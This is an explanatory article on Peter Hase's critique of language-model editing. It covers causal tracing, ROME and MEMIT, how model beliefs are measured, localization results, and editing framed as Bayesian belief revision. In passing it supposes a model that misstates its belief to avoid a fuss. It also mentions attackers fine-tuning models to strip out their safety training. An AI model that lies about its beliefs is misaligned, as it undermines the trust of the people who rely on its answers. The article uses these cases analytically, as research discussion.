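# Peter Hase's critique of model editing and its recasting as rational belief revision

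## What it means to edit a language model's beliefs

Model editing means changing what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact, usually through a small change to its weights, the numbers it learns in training. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues showed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) how to alter a single matrix inside such a model so that the model answers "Paris" instead. Developers want these edits because facts go out of date, models may contain private or dangerous information that should be removed, and retraining a large model is expensive.

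Peter Hase, a researcher who studies how language models arrive at their outputs, has questioned both the method and the goal of model editing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the place where a fact appears to be stored in a model does not predict where an edit will work. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) listed twelve open problems with the editing task itself. Their main diagnosis is that editing is belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. Philosophers have no agreed solution to this problem. The diagnosis presupposes that a language model has beliefs, or something close enough to beliefs that the same standards apply.

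### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The models in this literature are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. A layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. Its MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Meng and colleagues write this as a sum:

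state after layer *l* = state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The model computes its prediction from the last layer's state at the last position. Most of the editing methods discussed here change weights in the MLP layers, because several earlier studies had suggested that these layers work as a memory that takes in a representation of a subject and outputs stored properties of that subject. The usual test model is GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters and is small and old by present standards.

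### The editing task and its scores

An edit starts from a fact triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, is located in, France). The subject and relation form a prompt, "Paris is located in". The editor then supplies a new target answer, say "Italy", and the method changes the model's weights until the model gives that answer. Real uses would instead replace an outdated or wrong answer with a right one. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues use the example of the prompt "Beyoncé's latest album is", with *Cowboy Carter* as the new answer.

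Getting one new answer to one prompt is easy. The hard part is to change the answers that should change along with it and leave the others alone, so researchers usually report three scores. In the versions that Hase and colleagues used in 2023, a perfect edit gets 1 on each. The rewrite score is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

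Suppose GPT-J gives "Italy" a probability of 0.04 before the edit and 0.88 after it. The edit raised the probability by 0.84 out of a possible 0.96, so the score is 0.875. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings such as "Paris is situated in", often preceded by unrelated text.

The neighborhood score checks for spillover onto similar subjects. Marseille is also in France, and the edit isn't meant to change that. If the edit raises the probability of "Italy" after "Marseille is located in" from 0.04 to 0.28, the change is 0.24, a quarter of the largest change possible from that starting point. The score is 1 minus that fraction, or 0.75.

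The data for these tests usually come from CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the purpose. It has 21,919 records, each with a true fact, a false replacement, rewordings and neighboring subjects. Meng and colleagues used a coarser score, counting how often the model ranked the right object above the wrong one, but their results still show why one score is not enough. On GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning (further training, here of one layer on the new fact) succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.6% of the paraphrases, but only 10.3% of the neighborhood prompts, because the model had started giving the new answer for almost all neighboring subjects. ROME, a method that writes one new association into one MLP layer, scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same three tests. The unedited model scored 83.0% on the neighborhood prompts.

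These three scores don't measure whether the model's other outputs change to fit the new fact. If Paris is in Italy, then presumably the Louvre is too, but an edit that moves Paris to Italy can get full marks even if the model still outputs that the Louvre is in France.

### Detecting and updating beliefs in 2021

Hase's first paper on the subject, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs? Methods for Detecting, Updating, and Visualizing Model Beliefs* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2021), already covered logical consequences. They chose the word "belief" because, as Hase explains in the slides of his doctoral defence, *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, "fact" and "knowledge" are awkward words for information that may be false. He borrowed his definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a belief is an informational state separate from any motivation, so that even a thermostat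 has beliefs.

The paper tests a model's beliefs as one might test a person's, by asking again in other words and then asking about the consequences. Consistency across paraphrases was 69.5% on one dataset and 25.8% on another. Consistency under entailment, where a model that accepts a statement should also accept what follows from it, was 85.6%. Under the contrapositive it was only 16.5%, meaning that a model that rejected the consequence rarely rejected the statement that implied it. The high entailment figure is therefore weak evidence of connected beliefs, because a model that judged each sentence separately and got most of them right would produce similar results on both tests.

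The updating method was a learned optimizer, a second neural network that turns a requested edit into a change to the first network's weights. Its training objective rewarded edits that lasted through later edits, carried over to related statements and left other statements alone. The method worked well for single edits but not for long series of them. Edits carried over to paraphrases more easily than to entailed statements. They also made the model's answers much more consistent because, as Hase puts it in the slides, the model had been wrong in inconsistent ways. If the model's answer changed with the wording of the question, it hardly had a false belief to correct, so the edit may have created a belief instead.

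The paper also found errors harder to fix than to create. When the target was the correct answer to a question that the model had got wrong, updates succeeded 94.46% of the time. When the target was a plausible alternative taken from the model's own list of likely outputs, they succeeded 97.41% of the time. The failure rate was therefore about twice as high for corrections, at 5.5% compared with 2.6%. The difference probably has little to do with truth itself. The model already gave the alternatives a fair probability, but may have given the correct answer very little. Meng and colleagues therefore chose false targets that the model rated as unlikely when they designed CounterFact. This made the test harder, but CounterFact still measures how well a method can insert falsehoods, while developers mostly want to replace falsehoods with truths.

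The title of the 2023 conference version, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, no longer included the question.

### Whether a language model can have beliefs

Hase returned to the question with the philosopher Thomas Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), where they ask whether norms of rationality apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because it has no beliefs that could contradict each other. Whether a language model that contradicts itself is irrational or arational depends on whether it has beliefs.

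Hofweber and colleagues reject a quick argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and whatever one knows one also believes. Hofweber and colleagues object that people can learn from things that know nothing. A reader can learn about the world from a dictionary, and a walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed. The dictionary and the snow carry information, but neither knows or believes anything.

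Representing the world is not enough to make a state a belief either. A belief also has truth as its standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. The paper grants, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent things, but points out that imagination does too. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, while someone who only imagines it is not.

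The next premise concerns pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The standard for its internal states is how well they help predict the text. A model may well form an accurate picture of the world, since that helps with prediction. But if a simpler, inaccurate picture predicted the text better, it would meet this standard better. So a model that has only been pretrained has no beliefs, no matter how much it represents.

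Further training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards highly rated answers. If the raters reward truthfulness, training selects internal states partly for being true, and being true becomes part of their function. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings might do the same, and so might training text selected for its truth, though text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. The cautious conclusion is that such models "might well have beliefs".

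The argument depends most on this last step, which has the least support. Hofweber and colleagues raise the worry that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be true. They answer that human perception has a similar problem, since it shows people how things appear. This reply may put models and humans in the same position, but it leaves open how much training for truthfulness is enough and what happens when the same training also rewards being agreeable.

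If the argument holds, the rules for rationally changing beliefs do not directly govern an edit, because someone changes the model's weights from outside instead of giving it evidence. The rules for coherence at a single time still apply to the resulting beliefs. Once a model believes that Paris is in Italy, its other beliefs ought to fit with that, however it acquired the belief.

### The rival view

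Dennett's account is less demanding. It lets us ascribe beliefs to animals, robots or thermostats whenever talk of beliefs and desires explains their behaviour well. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (*Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*), Hase calls this a minority view among philosophers, but the host, Daniel Filan, argues for something close to it. Filan suggests that the snow differs from a believer because it does not use its information for anything. He also questions why, if we want to understand what a model does and why, it should matter whether its states aim at truth, as long as they combine with its goals to produce its behaviour.

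Hase's answer is practical. Explaining behaviour by beliefs plus desires works better when the two stay separate, and they do when beliefs track the truth rather than what is convenient. Filan offers another reason to care about truth. Many different pairings of beliefs and desires can produce exactly the same behaviour, and requiring the beliefs to be accurate helps to choose among them. Hase likes the idea and proposes testing whether a model with fixed goals changes its behaviour as a truth-seeker would when given more evidence. But he adds that nobody yet knows what language models treat as evidence.

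Hase regards belief as an abstraction whose use has to be justified. He thinks research on individual mechanisms inside models is too low-level to keep up with the models' growing abilities, so some higher-level description is necessary. He also warns against treating models as more human and more rational than they are.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their behaviour. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked for 16 different judgements or decisions about each case. From some of the answers they inferred a single number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in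 the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. On Dennett's criterion, this is good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs, at least about uncertain questions presented in the prompt, which differ from facts stored in the weights. The results give less support for attributing beliefs to the models normally used to test editing methods, which are probably near the weak end of this range.

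### Measuring the strength of a belief

Most modern accounts of belief revision deal in credences. A credence is the strength of a belief, expressed as a probability. Language models produce probabilities all the time, but they attach to tokens, and a credence attaches to a whole proposition. Hofweber and colleagues get from one to the other by means of a question: "Is it the case that Paris is in France?" They add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent ("yes", "yeah", "indeed" and so on), do the same for those that dissent, and define

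credence = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose the model gives assenting replies a total probability of 0.54 and dissenting replies 0.06. The other 0.40 goes to replies that do neither, such as a remark that an AI model cannot discuss the matter. The credence is the share of assent among the replies that take a side, which is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. The probability of assent alone, 0.54, would make the model look undecided. Researchers can approximate the credence using only the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no".

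The formula can give a model incoherent credences, such as 0.9 that Paris is in France and 0.3 that it is not, which add up to more than 1. Hofweber and colleagues intend this, because coherence is something a rational believer ought to achieve, and a measure of belief should be able to show when it is missing.

The formula measures revealed belief, meaning the belief a model's answers express. It assumes that the model understands the question and answers honestly. On AXRP, Filan gives the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of Italy but says France to avoid a fuss. The formula would assign that model a high credence that Paris is the capital of France, even though the model does not believe this. The researchers who proposed the formula acknowledge that their approach fails for models that can lie.

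Measuring a model's beliefs by something other than its answers has proved difficult. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the usual arguments against language models having beliefs are misguided and that the question is empirical. But they tested two existing methods of measuring such beliefs, and both failed to generalize in very basic ways. Another approach is to compare the beliefs a model reports with the decisions it makes. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) did this in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other. It found that reported beliefs imperfectly summarize what the decisions reveal, though the gaps were small for the strongest models.

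Editing makes the limit more serious because an edit directly changes the outputs that the formula uses to compute a credence. A model with a credence of 0.9 in a new fact may have revised a belief or only learned a new answer to a familiar question.

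## Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

One way to get beyond a model's answers is to find the part of the model that holds a fact and change that part. Researchers call this search localization, which means identifying which parts of a model carry a piece of information or produce a behaviour. An edit in the right place should change the fact itself instead of covering it with a new answer. ROME, the method behind the Space Needle example, relies on this idea, which Hase and colleagues tested in 2023.

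### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a method they called causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its internal representations, one for each token at each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. In one such example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
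3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy one saved representation back into its place, and the later layers compute as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that representation carried information about the answer.

The size of the recovery is the tracing effect:

tracing effect = P(true answer | noised subject, restored representation) − P(true answer | noised subject)

Restoring a single layer often has only a small effect, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.

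Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single representation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, could bring back 8.7 of those points. MLP layers accounted for much more of the effect at this position than attention did (a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts, and that attention in later layers copies the subject's properties to the end of the prompt.

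### How ROME and MEMIT write a new fact

ROME treats one matrix in an MLP layer as a lookup table. Multiplying the matrix by a key, a vector that represents the subject, gives a value, a vector that represents the subject's properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key by averaging the layer's activations over many short texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty if the model starts to treat the Space Needle as a different kind of thing. Finally it changes the matrix *W* so that the key *k* produces the new value *v*:

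new matrix = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* from the first term and *v* − *Wk* from the second, which add up to *v*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and it shapes the update so that the matrix's outputs for those keys change as little as possible. The update is called rank-one because it is the product of two vectors.

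This algebra works in any layer, so it doesn't determine which one to edit. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer. As a check, they applied ROME at different layers of GPT-2 XL and found that edits carried over best to rewordings around layer 18, within the region that tracing had identified.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for editing thousands of facts at once that relies on tracing in the same way. In GPT-J, tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. These layers all add to the same residual stream, so MEMIT can spread the required change across them. The first layer supplies a sixth of the change, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits on a question-answering dataset, MEMIT's edits succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ROME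 applied to one fact after another.

### Testing the link fact by fact

The results of tracing and editing matched when averaged across facts, which can happen even if tracing reveals nothing about where to edit any particular fact. Hase told AXRP that the project began with a puzzling result. Tracing placed about 20% of facts in later layers, so editing those facts there should have worked better, but early layers were still the better place to edit them.

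Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that each test concerned a fact stored in the model. They edited each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. For each fact and layer, they compared the rewrite score with the tracing effect, rescaled to run from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery). In the Space Needle example, a restoration that raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462 would have a rescaled tracing effect of 0.5.

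If tracing shows where to edit, edits at a layer should work best on the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on facts that tracing located at that layer. At most layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then pooled the edits across layers and measured how well the edited layer and the tracing effect predicted each edit's rewrite score. They used R², the share of the variation in the scores that a prediction accounts for. Always guessing the average score gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1. The layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, the tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and the two together gave 0.948, so tracing explained another 0.1% of the variation once the layer was known. Predictions from the layer were off by 0.02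 on average, and predictions from tracing were off by 0.21.

### Whether there was anything left to explain

The figure of 0.947 mostly reflects the gap between layer 28, the last layer tested, and the others, where ROME's average rewrite score was always above 96%. The size of the prediction errors implies that edits at layer 28 almost always failed. At the other layers nearly every edit worked, whatever the fact, so there was little variation for any measure to predict. The correlation of −0.13 is also limited by this lack of variation, because the average score at layer 6 was 99%.

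The appendices to the paper largely answer this objection, because they cover cases where scores varied more:

| Method and score | R² from layer alone | R² from layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, rewrite | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| MEMIT, rewrite | 0.677 | 0.678 |
| ROME, paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.303 |
| ROME, neighborhood | 0.011 | 0.015 |

With MEMIT, the choice of layer explained about two-thirds of the variation in edit success, and tracing explained almost none of the rest. Tracing added the most for ROME's paraphrase scores, where it explained a further 2.4 percentage points of the variation but left about 70% unexplained. Even a small predictive gain does not necessarily mean that editing works better where tracing locates a fact. When Hase and colleagues averaged ROME's three scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative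 at most layers.

The result held for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset, ZSRE, where tracing alone explained 4.2% of the variation in rewrite scores and the layer explained 79.5%. It also held when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting representations to zero instead of restoring them. The objection therefore weakens the headline number but not the conclusion. The experiments do not show whether the same is true of larger models or of knowledge that does not fit into a short English sentence.

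### Making the edit more like the trace

Inserting a false answer is a different task from restoring a true one, which might explain the missing connection. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks. In their example, the standard edit would insert "Sweden" after the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

- Tracing reversal trains the model to give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noised.
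- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and trains the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

Across four editing methods, tracing never added more than about one percentage point to the explained variation in rewrite scores for erasure and amplification, although these are the most natural tasks in which to expect a connection, since both act on the fact that the model already has. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has little practical use but is the closest match to tracing. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned five neighbouring layers on this task, tracing raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666. That gain was the largest for any task or method and is statistically significant, but it is too small to be of much use. Even in fact forcing, an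 editor would do better to ignore the trace and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues explain the result by how information builds up in the residual stream, with each layer adding a little. An edit at one layer may therefore override what earlier or later layers contribute. They sum up the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On AXRP, Hase said that a fact that seems to be stored at layer 10 can often be edited successfully at layer 5 or layer 15.

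If this explanation were complete, the order of the layers should hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues tested that in 2021 by swapping layers in BERT, an earlier language model. Hase recalled on the podcast that swapping two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 points, and swapping the first and last lowered it by about 30. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study as evidence that order matters little, and conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. Hase thinks even a 3-point loss is substantial, and finds it strange that information could enter at layer 5 or layer 15 with the same effect when the layers in between depend on what they receive. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, since Meng and colleagues were writing only about the middle layers and the worst damage came from swapping the first and last. But Hase called his explanation speculative,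 and the paper has no experiment that tests it directly.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more precise mechanism. An MLP layer computes a long vector of activations, then multiplies it by an output matrix to produce a shorter one. Changing the long vector along some directions has no effect on the shorter one. In one model they studied, these directions accounted for at least three quarters of the long vector's dimensions.

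A simplified example with two numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the first number is −1 when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and +1 when it is about the Colosseum, but the output matrix gives it no weight. The second number is 0 for both prompts, but would push the answer towards "Rome" if it were positive. Copying both numbers from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer. Copying only the part along the diagonal between the two directions gives (0, 1), which moves the answer towards "Rome" through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

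Makelov and colleagues found directions like this for real facts. Copying along one direction changed the model's answer, while copying the layer's entire activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that such interventions are roughly equivalent to rank-one edits. ROME can therefore succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact, which is what Hase and colleagues had observed. This explanation fits ROME better than fine-tuning, which isn't limited to rank-one changes but whose success was also unconnected to the tracing results.

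### Whether a fact has a location at all

Causal tracing is still informative despite these results. It helped identify the subject's last token as an important position, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing measures which representations carry a fact while the model recalls it, whereas an editing experiment measures where an intervention can change the answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the fact was stored.

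On AXRP, Filan proposed a more radical reading. If a method seems to show where a belief is stored, but editing works just as well somewhere else, perhaps the belief was never in one place. Hase agreed that the simple picture of localized information was potentially naive and said "we've probably disproved that". This goes further than the paper's own claims and its evidence. If editing and tracing answer different questions, a successful edit at layer 15 cannot show that a fact wasn't stored at layer 10.

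The traces are better evidence that storage is spread out. Only 74 of the 652 facts had effects concentrated in a few layers, meaning that at most three other layers had at least half the effect of the strongest layer. Tracing was no better at predicting edit success for these 74 facts, even though they came closest to having a clear location.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about a different behaviour, truthfulness. They started from an earlier method that picks out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the separate units in its attention layers) in the model Alpaca-7B and adjusts their outputs to make the model more truthful. With the original adjustments, these heads worked far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best adjustment they could find for each set of heads, and random sets were often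 just as effective as the chosen 16. Both came close to the result of training across all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched that result.

The apparent evidence for localization came from using a weak edit. The experiment concerns attention heads and a general tendency, so it provides little evidence about where a model stores a fact such as the Space Needle's location. But it supports the warning from Hase and colleagues that a successful edit does not confirm a localization claim, although many interpretability studies have used edits that way.

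### When localization does help

The main disagreement with Hase comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Unlearning means removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, having found that edits restricted to the parts it selects often do no better than edits to the whole model. Their explanation is that tracing looks for parts with a large effect on the output, and so tends to select those that turn a known fact into an answer. Changing those parts can leave the fact available to other parts of the model.

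Guo and colleagues instead targeted the layers where the model retrieves the fact. To find them, they trained probes to identify an athlete's sport at each layer. Probes are small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. Their accuracy rose steeply in the layers where the model was adding the sport to its representation of the athlete. The researchers then fine-tuned only the MLP layers in that range to replace the true sport with a false one, and compared the results with edits of similar size elsewhere in the model. They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

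The difference appeared when Guo and colleagues tested whether the edits would last. In multiple-choice questions, a format the training had not used, models edited at the lookup layers chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other models. They also retrained the edited models on the true answers for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes also detected much less of the original answer in the early layers of models edited at the lookup layers.

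This is good evidence that some kinds of localization help, though it contradicts Hase less than it seems to. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit worked and carried over to rewordings, but not whether retraining could undo it. They also asked whether the trace of an individual fact predicts the best layer for editing it, whereas Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts. Guo and colleagues' result shows that the choice of layers matters, which Hase and colleagues had also found, and that understanding how a model recalls facts can improve that choice. The retraining result comes from only one task, with three possible sports, because the facts in the other tasks were too easy or too hard to relearn for a meaningful comparison.

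Some researchers now edit without locating the fact first. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to models' moral judgements, skipped causal tracing and applied ROME at a software library's default layer. Unlearning researchers have continued to rely more on localization, but *SIMU* (2025) noted that most localization-based methods had been tested on models like BERT, and that how well they carry over to models that generate text one token at a time was largely unexplored.

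Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, so there is nothing to check a localization method against. Comparing it with another localization method would only show whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by first choosing which parameters will store certain information, then training the model on it. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method changes those parameters. This test can measure how precise a method is when a fact has a known location, but it can't show whether facts in ordinary models have a specific location.

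## What a rational edit would have to achieve

Someone who knew exactly which weights to change would still have to decide what else the model should output after the edit. If an edit makes the model say that Paris is in Italy, the editor must also decide which city it should name as the capital of France. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues argue that such questions belong to belief revision, and that editing research has inherited that field's unsolved problems.

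### Two theories of belief revision

AGM, the classical theory of belief revision, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It deals with full belief, so an agent either believes a sentence or does not. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the agent should give up the beliefs that explain least and carry the least information. Suppose someone believes that the Louvre is in Paris and that the Louvre is in France, then learns that Paris is in Italy. They must give up one of the two beliefs about the Louvre, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Philosophers have proposed many rules for choosing, but none is generally accepted.

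Bayesian theories deal in credences instead. An agent that receives evidence *E* should change its credence in a hypothesis *H* by Bayes' rule:

new credence in *H* = P(*E* if *H* is true) × old credence in *H* / P(*E*)

The usual argument for this approach is that agents with other credences would accept bets that are sure to lose money. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The agent would pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets, one on each outcome, that together are certain to pay out 1.

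Hase and colleagues take the Bayesian theory as their standard because it is the most widely accepted one and because many consequences of a new fact are only probable. Someone who learns where a person studied should change their guess about that person's job, but cannot be sure of it. Of the paper's twelve problems, five concern the definition of the editing task, three concern benchmarks, and four concern the assumption that models have beliefs that anyone can edit. (Hase and colleagues count thirteen in the journal version.)

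### What should follow from a new fact

Two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945, is an extreme case. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so it seems to support the second statement and therefore the first, even though nobody has looked at a raven.

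Hase and colleagues adopt the solution that a green apple does support "all ravens are black", but how strongly depends on how many objects remain unseen. Suppose every raven so far has been black, and there is a 10% chance that exactly one unseen object is a raven of another colour. If only one object remains and it is a green apple, the probability that all ravens are black rises from 0.9 to 1. If a thousand objects remain, seeing one green apple raises it only to about 0.9001.

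A surprising answer from an edited model may therefore come from a bad edit or from unusual background beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked which. Researchers can investigate this by asking the model what it believes. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying how sycophancy affects models' reasoning, takes the probability a model states before it sees some evidence, calculates how Bayes' rule would update it, and compares the result with the model's new answer. This makes much of the problem one of measurement, and Hase and colleagues recommend similar checks. But a model with absurd starting beliefs can pass such a test, and developers who correct a model want its answers to be true as well as consistent.

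A new fact can also leave several possibilities open. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it is unclear what probability an edited model should give to "American" as Obama's nationality. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to the actual one, but often no single world is clearly the most similar. Simple edits raise the same problem. An edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves open where the prime minister lives instead.

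A Bayesian can object that nobody has to pick one world. Lewis was analysing counterfactuals, statements about what would be true if something false were true, whereas someone who learns a new fact can keep every possibility open and reweigh them all. Suppose a model gives these probabilities before the edit:

| | American | Canadian |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Trudeau | 0.002 | 0.98 |

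If the two nationalities are independent and we ignore other countries, "both American" has a weight of 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.00198, and "both Canadian" has a weight of 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.00098. Once the model learns that the two are compatriots, the probabilities become about 0.67 and 0.33. The theory gives an exact answer, but the objection turns the problem of many worlds into the problem of background beliefs. The answer depends on whether the model gave a near impossibility a probability of 0.001 or 0.002, and nobody knows what that number should be.

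An editor can avoid much of this difficulty by supplying more detail. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes each new fact in several paragraphs, with background and likely consequences. If the new "fact" is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. To write such a description, the editor has to know what else should be true in the world where the new fact holds.

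### Whether a model should accept every edit

Developers would like to be able to change any belief a model holds, a goal Hase and colleagues call complete corrigibility. The best test of an editing method is to change a core belief, one that many others depend on. But the consequences of these edits are the hardest to work out. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Evaluators can't score the edited model without knowing what it should believe about such questions.

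A model should also resist some edits. A typical dataset pairs the prompt "The Space Needle is in" with the answer "London" and gives no source, evidence or conversation. A person who heard this would want to know who said it and why. Chatbot users sometimes assert falsehoods, and attackers fine-tune models to remove their safety training. Editing benchmarks do not specify whether the request comes from someone the model should trust, so they cannot distinguish justified resistance from a failed edit.

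One could answer that the two goals apply separately to weight edits and prompts. A developer who edits the weights has already decided that the new fact should hold, while a claim in a prompt is testimony for the model to evaluate. This works as long as only trusted people can change the weights, but anyone can edit a model whose weights are public. Even a trusted person's edit may lack context, because "London" alone does not indicate whether someone moved the tower, built a second one or found a mistake in the records, which would have different consequences.

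The remaining problem in this group is how much computation to spend on coherence. A person who sees something puzzling thinks about it for a while and then moves on. A model that acts in the world should likewise not spend all its computation on consistency. Hase and colleagues point out that comparisons of editing methods do not control for how much computation each method uses.

### The difficulty of writing tests

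The three problems with benchmarks arise even where the theory is clear:

- **Probable consequences are hard to label.** If biologists discover a new species and classify it as a vertebrate, how likely is it to be venomous? Experts may reasonably disagree, and an average of their answers may represent nobody's view.
- **Many test facts are vague.** One dataset used in editing research contains the claim that half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck". CounterFact treats "actor" as the only right answer for Tom Hanks's profession, though a Google search listed 13.
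- **Tests seldom target real errors.** Most insert falsehoods, as CounterFact does. The errors that remain in a capable model tend to concern difficult subjects, such as graduate-level science, where reliable labels are hardest to get. New events after a model's training data ends are easier to use, but may not represent old misunderstandings.

### Whether the beliefs are editable

The last group concerns whether a model has a single set of beliefs to edit. A model may simulate many different people. On AXRP, Hase gives the example of a model that answers one wording of a question as an educated liberal would and another wording as a conservative expert would. An edit to such a model does not specify whose belief should change. A model may also be more like a database, in which case the people who built it are responsible for its contradictions.

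It is also unclear where a model expresses its credences. An 80% credence that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter* could mean that the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the title, or a probability of 1 to the sentence "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit to one may leave the other unchanged. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found such a gap in games. In early rounds, models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did, though updating grew worse as the games went on.

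The most basic worry is that models may never have learned to revise beliefs. If a model can hold coherent beliefs at all, some setting of its weights should combine a new fact with everything that fits it. But it is unclear why a few training steps on "Beyoncé's last studio album is" and "Cowboy Carter" would lead to that setting. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text and training on human feedback uses a fixed set of ratings, so neither requires a model to absorb news about a changing world. An edit adds training in next-token prediction, which seems to have little to do with revising beliefs. Hase and colleagues mention one finding to the contrary, that models sometimes learn more from sources that proved informative earlier in fine-tuning.

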